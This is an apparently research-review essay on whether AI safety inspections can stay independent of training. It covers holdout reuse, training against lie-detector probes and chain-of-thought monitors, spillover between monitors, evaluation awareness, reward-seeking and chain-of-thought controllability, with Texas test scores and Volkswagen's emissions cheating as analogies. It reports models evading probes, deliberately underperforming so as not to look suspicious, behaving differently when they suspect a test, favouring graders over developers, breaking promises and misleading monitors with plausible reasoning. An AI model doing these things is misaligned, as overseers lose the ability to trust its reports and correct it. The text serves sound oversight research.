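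Internals can also help explain behaviour that people have already seen. If a model sabotages a piece of research, investigators need to know whether it made a mistake, misunderstood its instructions or meant to do harm. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking", and that this is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards immediate safety work. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the text they produce may explain less of their behaviour. Redwood considers internal evidence useful as moderate support for an interpretation, but not as its main basis.

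Evidence that can't persuade the public may still be useful inside a company. Staff who trust a probe can restrict a suspicious model's access or watch it more closely, which is a much smaller step than withdrawing it. A company could also commit in advance to a specific response if an agreed measurement crosses a threshold, so that nobody has to persuade others to act when it does. Redwood advises researchers to focus on methods that find bad behaviour, or on detectors cheap and robust enough for developers to keep using while they change the model in response to the results.

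## Can one inspection be kept independent of training?

Developers want to keep using a detector while they change a model, but each change they make because of the detector's readings makes the next reading weaker evidence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a way to limit this problem. Machine-learning researchers fit a model to a training set, then measure it on a test set that played no part in the fitting. Amodei wants to use methods such as human feedback as the training set for alignment, and interpretability as the test set.

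In a note to the essay, he concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability results, because doing so destroys the independence of the signal. He adds that they should avoid consulting those results too many times in one production run to decide what to change, because each time "leaks bits of information" about the test into the training process, though much more slowly than direct training does.

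The second restriction fits poorly with the essay's main analogy, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to follow the treatment. Doctors can repeat a scan because the drug is unlikely to hide a tumour from the scanner, but developers have reason to fear that training will hide a model's flaws from inspection.

### What repeated looks cost

A holdout is data set aside for testing a model. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that a model's score on a holdout is an accurate estimate of its performance only while the model is independent of the holdout data. Teams in a machine-learning competition never see that data, but they see their scores and adjust their models in response. This makes their models depend on the holdout, so their scores can keep rising while true performance stays the same.

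Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the error can become. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. A simulated analyst picked variables that correlated with the label in the training data and kept only those that showed the same correlation in the holdout. The analyst then combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the same holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

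That figure comes from many small chance agreements added together. The analyst kept a variable only if its average agreement with the label was above 0.01, one standard deviation of chance, in both sets. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass by chance, with an average agreement of about 0.015. Their sum has a mean of 7.6 and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. A normally distributed sum with these values is above zero 63% of the time.

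A developer could make the same mistake with a deception probe by trying many small training changes, keeping those that improve the probe's readings on one set of conversations, and then using the same set for the final test.

The paper also offers a way to count the damage, which gives Amodei's "bits" an exact meaning. Suppose an auditor estimates how often a probe raises an alarm on a model by testing 726 randomly chosen conversations. A fresh estimate of this kind will be wrong by ten percentage points or more less than once in a million times. The auditor tells the developer only whether the estimate is above an agreed limit. After *k* such answers there are 2ᵏ possible records, and the developer might have built a different model in response to each. Therefore

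P(misleading after *k* answers) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(misleading when fresh)

| Answers already given | Possible records | Highest possible chance that the next estimate is off by ten points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | No guarantee |
| 20, with at most two alarms | 211 | 0.02% |

These are upper limits, and the real risk is usually lower because few developers respond to answers in the most damaging way. The last row shows that expected answers add very little risk. If an auditor almost always reports a pass, the developer learns almost nothing about the test from each pass.

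Dwork and colleagues built their main method, Thresholdout, on a similar idea. An analyst submits a measurement made on the training data, and a program compares it with the same measurement on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the analyst's figure. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and counts this as a correction. After a fixed number of corrections, it stops answering. On the random data, the method's accuracy estimates were correct to within four percentage points, the margin its settings allowed. Hardt notes that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the number of cases in the holdout.

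However, the formal guarantee requires about 14 million cases, based on the constants in the paper's theorem, for 100 questions with up to ten corrections, all accurate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The researchers used less demanding settings in their experiments, and those were enough to prevent the error there.

More seriously, the method protects only against luck in the choice of cases. It keeps the score on 726 conversations close to the score on all similar conversations. If the model has learned to lie in a way the probe can't detect, the probe will give a reassuring score on all of them, and a new set of conversations won't help. Counting answers guards against this only if a developer would hardly ever produce an evasive model by accident. In MacDermott's example, one misaligned model in ten passes before anyone has used the test, so the calculation guarantees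 nothing after four answers. To find out whether a probe has stopped tracking deception, researchers need examples in which they know whether the model was deceptive.

### Should developers train on internals at all?

Amodei's first restriction has caused more argument than his second. Rohan Subramani reviews the dispute in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) and quotes two writers who oppose such training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly aligned thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

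In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called training with interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyse that method. Otherwise they teach the model to defeat the technique, and can no longer observe its behaviour where they most need to.

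The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that he doesn't know whether using internals in frontier training would be good overall, but it would be a clear mistake not to find out. He points out that all training optimizes some stand-in for the behaviour people want. By convention, developers treat outputs as acceptable training targets and chain of thought as off limits, and he sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there. Using internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as getting a model to act for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching.

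These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei is warning about production models and Nanda is defending research. Nanda adds that the technique would be very awkward to use in current frontier training systems, so he sees no imminent risk or benefit. A developer could fund the research and still keep probes out of every commercial training run.

The remaining disagreement is about whether internals deserve special protection. Even if Nanda is right that they don't differ in kind from outputs, developers still need to leave some measure out of training. They can hardly leave out outputs, because the purpose of training is useful work, so internals are a natural choice. But developers don't necessarily have to leave out every internal measure.

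Subramani tentatively takes this middle position, suggesting that developers should be more open to training on stand-ins for good behaviour if they use strong, varied signals and hold some others back for evaluation. One argument for this is that current models seem mostly helpful, honest and harmless after years of training on judgments of their outputs.

That argument is partly circular, because people know about current models mainly from the kind of output that training has optimized. Subramani also accepts that models oversell incomplete work, make their failures less obvious and rarely mention flaws unless someone asks. A grader could easily reward all three by mistake. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to training on judgments of output because, although it solves some problems, it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to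 find. Subramani thinks that attempts to fix the visible faults are more likely to produce real alignment than hidden scheming, but isn't confident.

### What decided between honesty and evasion

Both sides predict what happens when a detector influences training. Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, tested these predictions with a probe in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025).

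They first built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks an AI system whether there have been problems with its recommendations. According to the background facts, the system recently recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this, and the deceptive answer denies that anything unusual happened.

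The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on 5% of the examples, using the known labels. They then simulated people choosing the better answer in each remaining pair. A cheap reviewer, who can't spot lies, prefers the deceptive answer. When the probe flags an answer, it goes to an expensive reviewer, who can. The simulation gave an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and set the chance of choosing the truthful answer at

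P(truth chosen) = exp(*R*ₜ) / [exp(*R*ₜ) + exp(*R*_d)]

where *R*ₜ and *R*_d are the scores of the truthful and deceptive answers. An undetected lie therefore wins 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12%. Training on these choices still rewards lying, as long as the probe misses the lie. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would learn to be honest or learn to lie undetected.

The result depended heavily on the training method. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers of its own to each question. A reward model trained on the reviewers' choices scores them, and training reinforces the higher-scoring ones. GRPO lets the model explore, so it can come across lies that score well. The paper gives these figures for three finished models, each tested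 on the same 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Answers from the finished model that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers rose abruptly to over 85% once the probe caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With DPO, deception increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

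The third factor was how far training could move the model from its starting point. GRPO maximises

*J* = *R* − *β* × *D*_KL

where *R* is the reward, *D*_KL measures how much the model's answers differ from those of a reference model, and *β* sets the price of differing. When the probe caught about 70% of lies and *β* was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. As *β* rose, deception fell towards zero. With a probe that caught about 90%, *β* made much less difference. The penalty helps only because the reference model is fairly honest. It would hold a deceptive model in place just as firmly.

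Cundy and Gleave also looked at the probe's scores for the model that had learned to lie in 93% of its answers. Nearly all the lies scored below the threshold the researchers had used in labelling, so the probe failed by that standard. But many still scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these lies, but with more false alarms.

The setting favours honesty in several ways. The starting models had already been trained for honesty, every comparison paired a truth with a lie, and each lie contradicted facts in the same conversation. A simulated reviewer is also more consistent than a person. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of frontier reasoning models could keep the penalty so strong, since these developers tend to use ever smaller values of *β*.

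FAR.AI later tested the approach on larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set the probe to catch 99% of lies and trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high, and the figure for the largest model comes from a single run. The researchers also held the distance from the reference model roughly constant, so the result doesn't show what would happen if larger models could move further from it.

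The probe worked less well on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained it on a different set of examples and then used it on Qwen models, it had to flag more than 30% of truthful answers to catch 90% of lies. In another test, they trained the probe on answers written by other models and used it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones.

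In both FAR.AI studies, the probe affected only the choice between answers. The Obfuscation Atlas, a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, examined the riskier case where the probe's score is part of the reward. According to a summary by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, models learned to evade the probe, but a strong enough penalty for diverging from the reference model, or a large enough weight on the probe's score, prevented this evasion.

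Yudkowsky is therefore right that training against a detector pushes a model toward evading it, since evasion appeared whenever the detector was weak and the model had room to explore. These experiments don't support a ban on all such training. But developers can't safely rely on the good outcomes either, because they would need to know how often the detector catches lies that nobody has labelled. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional held-out monitoring to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in labelling.

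### When training on one signal changes another

Keeping a second inspection out of training helps only if training against the first doesn't also make the second less reliable. That effect is a form of feedback spillover, and Aether Research, an AI safety group, published an experiment on it in July 2026.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on short programming tasks from the environment used in the Obfuscation Atlas. A solution earned the task reward if it passed a visible test, so the model could cheat by special-casing that test. They used six measures of suspicion, two of which were linear probes. The other four came from two language models, a weaker one based on Claude Haiku 3 and a stronger one from DeepSeek, which each read the output both with and without the chain of thought. In each run except the controls, they penalised the model for a high score on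 one measure and tracked the other five. The control runs had no penalty.

They followed two changes. The first was the average suspicion score for cheating solutions. If it falls, the model is evading the measure as the developers originally set it. The second was *d*′ ("d prime"), which records how well the measure separates cheating from honest work. It is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

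AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A *d*′ of 0 is no better than guessing.

In one run, the researchers trained against the weaker chain-of-thought monitor and held out the stronger one, which read the same text. The stronger monitor's *d*′ still fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 99.6% to 81.0%. Under the same assumption of normal scores, catching 90% of the cheating would have meant flagging under 1% of the honest solutions at first and about half of them by the end.

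The stronger monitor still rated cheating as suspicious, but it now rated honest solutions as more suspicious than before, because the model's honest and dishonest work had come to look alike. The probes failed for a similar reason, and they and the remaining language-model monitors ended the run with a *d*′ of about zero. A developer who tracked only the ratings for cheating would have missed this kind of failure.

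The researchers chose that run as a case study, so it isn't typical. On average, training against the weaker monitors degraded the probes, and training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors. Training against the stronger monitors seemed to make most of the other measures better at separating cheating from honest work. The model rarely fooled the stronger monitors, and it found ways to cheat under them only when the penalty was very small.

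This last result supports Subramani's preference for strong signals in training, but the evidence is thin. The researchers trained one starting model in one environment a few dozen times, and many of their error ranges are wide. The averages for *d*′ include only runs in which cheating ever exceeded 10%, which leaves out runs where the model stayed honest. In some conditions, a held-out measure degraded more than the one in training, and the researchers don't know why. They advise against putting much confidence in the effect of any particular pair of measures.

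The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training can make a probe fail by changing the model's activations. To get a probe score, the researchers passed the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and read the activations there. A fall in the score therefore came from a change in what the model wrote. An auditor would normally read the trained model's own activations. These might still contain evidence that was missing from the text, or they might have changed too much for the old probe to work.

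Still, the researchers could not have predicted whether training on a probe would help or harm the language-model monitors. A company that trains on one type of measure and holds out another needs a test or a theoretical reason to believe the second is safe, beyond the fact that it works differently.

### Rules for a held-out inspection

The first requirement is a log of every use of the inspection and what people changed afterwards. In the reusable holdout experiment, a simulated analyst used the holdout to check some variables, and that apparently harmless step spoiled the final test. An informal look at a probe's readings can do the same if it influences the next training run. Software should keep the log wherever possible, because people can miss uses, as when Anthropic and OpenAI both exposed their models' reasoning to graders without realising it.

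Once developers have a log, they can limit how many times they check the inspection results. The limit can be higher if auditors answer only yes or no, and if they investigate faults with one set of cases and save another for the final verdict. Forbidding checks until the end of training would be too strict. In the Aether runs, measures that degraded usually did so over some time, so a few earlier checks could give a developer the chance to stop. By the calculation above, five yes-or-no checks add little risk. The developer should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, because they could otherwise use the checks to adjust the run until the alarms stop.

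Developers should measure spillover before they rely on a held-out inspection. They can train a copy of the model on tasks where a program can tell whether it cheated, and record how well the inspection separates cheating from honest work at several points in training. They also need a control run without the training signal, because most of Aether's measures degraded slightly even when the researchers penalised nothing. The copy and its tasks should be as close as possible to the real ones, because FAR.AI's probes did badly on unfamiliar answers.

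Thresholds need resetting after training. Suppose cheating solutions score 60 on average and honest ones 20, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the inspection flags scores above 40. It catches 98% of the cheating. After training, the averages fall to 35 and 5, with the same standard deviation. The inspection still separates the two groups well, with a *d*′ of 3 instead of 4, but the old threshold catches only 31% of the cheating. Lowering it to 20 catches 93%, with false alarms on 7% of honest solutions. Cundy and Gleave saw room for such a correction in their most deceptive model, and Aether's results suggest that models more often evade a held-out measure than destroy its ability to separate the groups. To choose the new threshold, developers need labelled examples from the finished model, which they don't have for hidden aims that nobody planted. They should not reuse the cases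 they are saving for the final evaluation.

If a held-out inspection finds a serious fault, retraining from scratch is usually better than patching, as MacDermott's example showed. Retraining still uses up one of the looks if the inspection result guides the choice of the next recipe. A compromise that takes less compute is to return to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, fix whatever in the training tasks rewarded it, and continue from there. This discards the later updates that may have taught the model to hide the fault, but it works only if the developer saved the checkpoint and can tell when the fault began.

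## Can a model recognise an inspection and shape what it shows?

Keeping an inspection out of training doesn't help if the model behaves differently during the inspection. A coding agent that would normally edit the tests for `is_prime` might infer from some artificial detail that it is in an evaluation and leave the test file alone, then edit the tests in a real project without any change to its parameters.

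To game an inspection, a model has to recognise it and be able to alter the evidence that the inspectors read, and its behaviour has to depend on what it thinks they want. Actions are the easiest evidence to alter, since the model only has to refrain from cheating for one run. Written reasoning should be harder to alter, because the model may have to keep a plan out of the text it uses to solve the problem.

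*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Even partial recognition can distort a result. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of the runs it believes are real work and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real ones, inspectors will measure a cheating rate of 2%, but the rate in real use will be 9%.

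The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model writes in its chain of thought that it may be in an evaluation. OpenAI did this for six models in November 2026, using one test and a sample of real sessions with Codex, its coding agent. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at the test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions. Other tests may be less obvious. The figures for real sessions show that models sometimes mistake real work for a test, and they may then behave as if they were being inspected.

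The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Højmark and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI had already found in 2025 that awareness could weaken alignment training as well as measurement. Their training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

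Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often engage in "metagaming", which means reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario they are in. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model might ignore a warning if it thinks the warning is an artificial obstacle in a test of persistence, but obey the same warning in real use. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

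Awareness of being tested also makes low scores on ability tests hard to interpret, because a model that won't do a task can score as low as one that can't. Two experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at devising biological threats, and thezvi suspects that it recognised the evaluation and underperformed. But the model may just be weak at this task. Another outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra in its own biological tests.

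Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When the task requires tools, a separate language model simulates their responses, using a snapshot of the project's files and a record of the original tool calls. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal that the environment is artificial. It also notes that newer models may easily recognise a test setting that was realistic enough for earlier ones, so tests need to be checked again for each generation.

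### Recognition that the model doesn't write down

A model may suspect it is being tested without writing so in its reasoning, and a count of written suspicions misses these cases. To look for them, developers can train a probe on the model's internal activations to tell obvious tests from ordinary requests. If the probe gives a high reading when the model writes nothing about testing, that suggests the model is aware of the test without saying so. But test prompts may also be shorter, tidier or more dramatic than real ones, so the probe could be detecting style. Developers can reduce this risk by matching the two sets of prompts as closely as possible.

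*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic used an activation monitor during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes. This figure can't be compared directly with those for written suspicion, which come from finished models and concern tests rather than graders.

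Researchers can check whether an agent's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by using steering to suppress that awareness and then repeating the task. If the agent now edits the test file more often, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the awareness may be harmless, or the steering may not have fully suppressed it.

Anthropic reported tests of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, its later card for Claude Fable 5 includes a related finding that the model increasingly represented whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this representation could affect what the model did.

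A change in behaviour after such an intervention may mean only that steering has made the model less competent or less cautious in general. To check for this, researchers need to compare the result with the effect of subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size. Even if the comparison rules out a general effect, the result shows how the model behaves with one representation weakened, which may differ from how it behaves when it classifies its situation as unobserved.

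### Does the model follow the grader or the developer?

A model that recognises an inspection could still behave as usual. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a method for measuring how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this dependence reward-seeking. Their definition of a grader includes monitors in real use as well as reward models in training.

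Reward-seeking is hard to see because graders usually reward what developers want, though the two occasionally conflict by accident. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training reasoned that it should give the answer the grader rewarded, and answered 4.

A researcher could create more such conflicts by describing the grader in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues present a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats a contrast between a grader and a user as a test, then writes code in the style the user preferred. They chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

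They therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test began. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that presented a false claim as fact, and trained the model on them. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

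grader gap = *r*₁ − *r*₂

where *r*₁ is how often the first copy used comprehensions instead of loops, and *r*₂ is how often the second copy did. If the rates are 70% and 25%, the gap is 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

The second authority helps rule out simpler explanations. If the documents mentioned only a grader that likes comprehensions, the model might use them because it assumed that users like them too, or because it had just read so much about them. Those explanations are less likely when each copy reads about both styles and has to choose whose preference to follow.

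The researchers applied the method to several versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that improved its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour trended upward during the run. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between those two stayed comparatively flat. This makes it less likely that the upward trend appeared just because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

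The same method gave more worrying results for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turned out to require the tool. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
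| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 9% came from runs in which the model believed that leadership wanted the task finished and only the grader wanted honesty. An inspector who saw only those runs would have concluded that the model kept its promises. The pattern also appeared in a second evaluation, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

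The researchers checked the measurement on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy favoured.

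The o3 versions had no safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently. The upward trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, so the documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. Højmark and colleagues consider reward-seeking a property of a model on a given kind of task, so a large gap in coding doesn't imply one in ordinary conversation. The gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader, since it might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim.

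The study also found that, in evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of those actions therefore came without written reasoning about the grader, so anyone relying on the reasoning could miss them.

### How well models can control their written reasoning

To hide a plan, a model may have to leave it out of its chain of thought and still solve the task. In March 2026, OpenAI and several university researchers published a study of this ability, which they called CoT controllability. They built more than 13,000 tasks to measure it. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a relevant word. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

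OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives the frontier models of the time scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for controlling their chains of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that OpenAI's range probably leaves out. The abstract of the study itself, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on instructions such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome".

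The models complied with similar instructions 37.8% to 69.3% of the time when these applied to their final answers, so a general weakness at following instructions doesn't fully explain why they failed to follow them in their reasoning. They often noticed their own failures. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", remarked in its reasoning that it had already used the word and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores by at most four percentage points.

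OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time. Within months, its own models had become much better at the test. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these figures from the GPT-6 Astra system card, for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Instructions followed in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
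| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The length matters because models have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 0.3% was for reasoning 10,000 characters long, so it doesn't belong in the same table. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that models like GPT-6 Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It based this largely on tests in which the model was told to try.

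The test measures whether a model obeys a user, which is only a proxy for whether it can conceal something. A model might follow an instruction about capital letters but be unable to hide a plan, or it might hide a plan well without being told to. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared different kinds of control over reasoning with monitorability in twelve models. Models that were better at adding material to their reasoning or changing its style were mostly easier to monitor. Only the ability to suppress material was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. A developer who averages the scores for all instructions could therefore miss an increase in this ability, and the paper recommends reporting suppression separately.

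### Why reinforcement learning can push control either way

The March study and a later one from OpenAI appear to conflict on how reinforcement learning affects controllability. The March study tracked a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, and found that its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and data written by other models can each increase controllability. Their study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

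Both findings can be true, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever its tasks reward. The small model was trained on mathematics, where a correct answer earns the reward whether or not the reasoning follows a user's style instructions. Such training does nothing to maintain the model's ability to follow those instructions in its reasoning, and may weaken it. A frontier model is trained on a much wider range of tasks, some of which may reward close attention to detailed instructions. That habit could spread from the model's answers to its reasoning, just as penalties on outputs changed ungraded reasoning in the spillover experiments.

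Length may also explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason for longer, which makes it harder to follow a rule that applies to every sentence. A model could therefore score worse after training even if it controls reasoning of a given length as well as before. These explanations are conjectures. To test them, researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics alone and another on a mixture of tasks, then compare their scores on reasoning of equal length.

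A member of the March study's team made a similar guess about Claude in a comment on Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. The researcher suggested that newer Claude models score lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they had more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or because Anthropic may have put direct pressure on the older model's reasoning. If the second explanation is right, whether training rewards a model for shaping its reasoning matters more than how much training it gets.

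A model may also learn to adjust its reasoning to suit instructions by training on transcripts from an earlier model that already does so. Developers could then pass on this controllability without ever grading the new model's reasoning.

A model that can do the task without writing anything down also has less need to control its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues measured this ability separately and found that it improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, meaning that the model predicts text better before reinforcement learning begins. Baker and colleagues expected monitoring to become less reliable as this ability grows.

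The researchers expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent, but they call both their measures imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the researchers' tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding a monitor.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

A model can mislead a monitor by giving a plausible reason for what it is doing, even if it leaves nothing out. In a simulated security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of runs when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame.

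Baker and colleagues found the reverse in OpenAI's coding tasks, where the agent wrote openly about cheating and its reasoning helped the monitor detect it. GPT-6 Astra may have written justifications that its monitor accepted, but the reported figures don't show that it meant to mislead anyone. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why the monitor did worse or state how many runs the comparison included.

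The choice of monitor may be part of the reason. The institute warned that models from the same family can share blind spots, so one may fail to flag an argument that an unrelated model would flag. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Inspectors can guard against this and still use the reasoning. They could have one monitor score the actions alone and another score both the actions and the reasoning, then have a person review every run that only the first monitor flags. This would cost more and produce more false alarms, since honest reasoning often does explain an odd action, but it would also catch cases where an explanation made a violation look innocent.

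## What happens when an inspection decides whether a model is released?

When a release depends on an inspection, failing can cost the developer months of sales, so it may adjust the model, the test or the choice of inspector until the model passes. Schools and carmakers have long faced similar incentives. In two well-documented cases, a second measurement showed how misleading the official one had become.

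### Test scores in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate, and the state rated schools by their students' results. The share of students passing all their tests rose from a little over half in 1994 to more than three quarters in 1998.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND checked these gains in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). They compared the TAAS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of students, with no consequences for them or their schools. From 1994 to 1998, the average NAEP reading score of Texas fourth-graders rose from 212 to 217 on a 500-point scale, while the national average rose from 212 to 215. On a common scale, the gains on the TAAS were several times larger than those on NAEP. The score gap between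 white students and students of colour was also shrinking quickly on the TAAS but growing slightly on NAEP.

Some of the improvement was real. The NAEP mathematics scores of Texas fourth-graders rose by 11 points between 1992 and 1996, roughly three times the national gain. Some difference between NAEP and the state test, the TAAS, was also likely because the TAAS followed the Texas curriculum. But schools had been preparing students for the TAAS's particular content and format. Measuring how much of the TAAS gain came from that preparation required a separate test such as NAEP, which covered the same subjects but which schools had no reason to prepare for.

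### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen could not sell its diesel cars in the United States until they met a limit on nitrogen oxide emissions. In the certification test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Manufacturers mostly ran this test themselves and sent the results to the regulator, which repeated some of the tests.

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) that both Volkswagens met the emissions limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly met the limit on the road.

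Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. It kept changing its tests to find the cause, and the regulators refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation. Volkswagen then admitted that its software detected the certification test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, which covered about 482,000 cars, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

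### Where the comparison with AI fails

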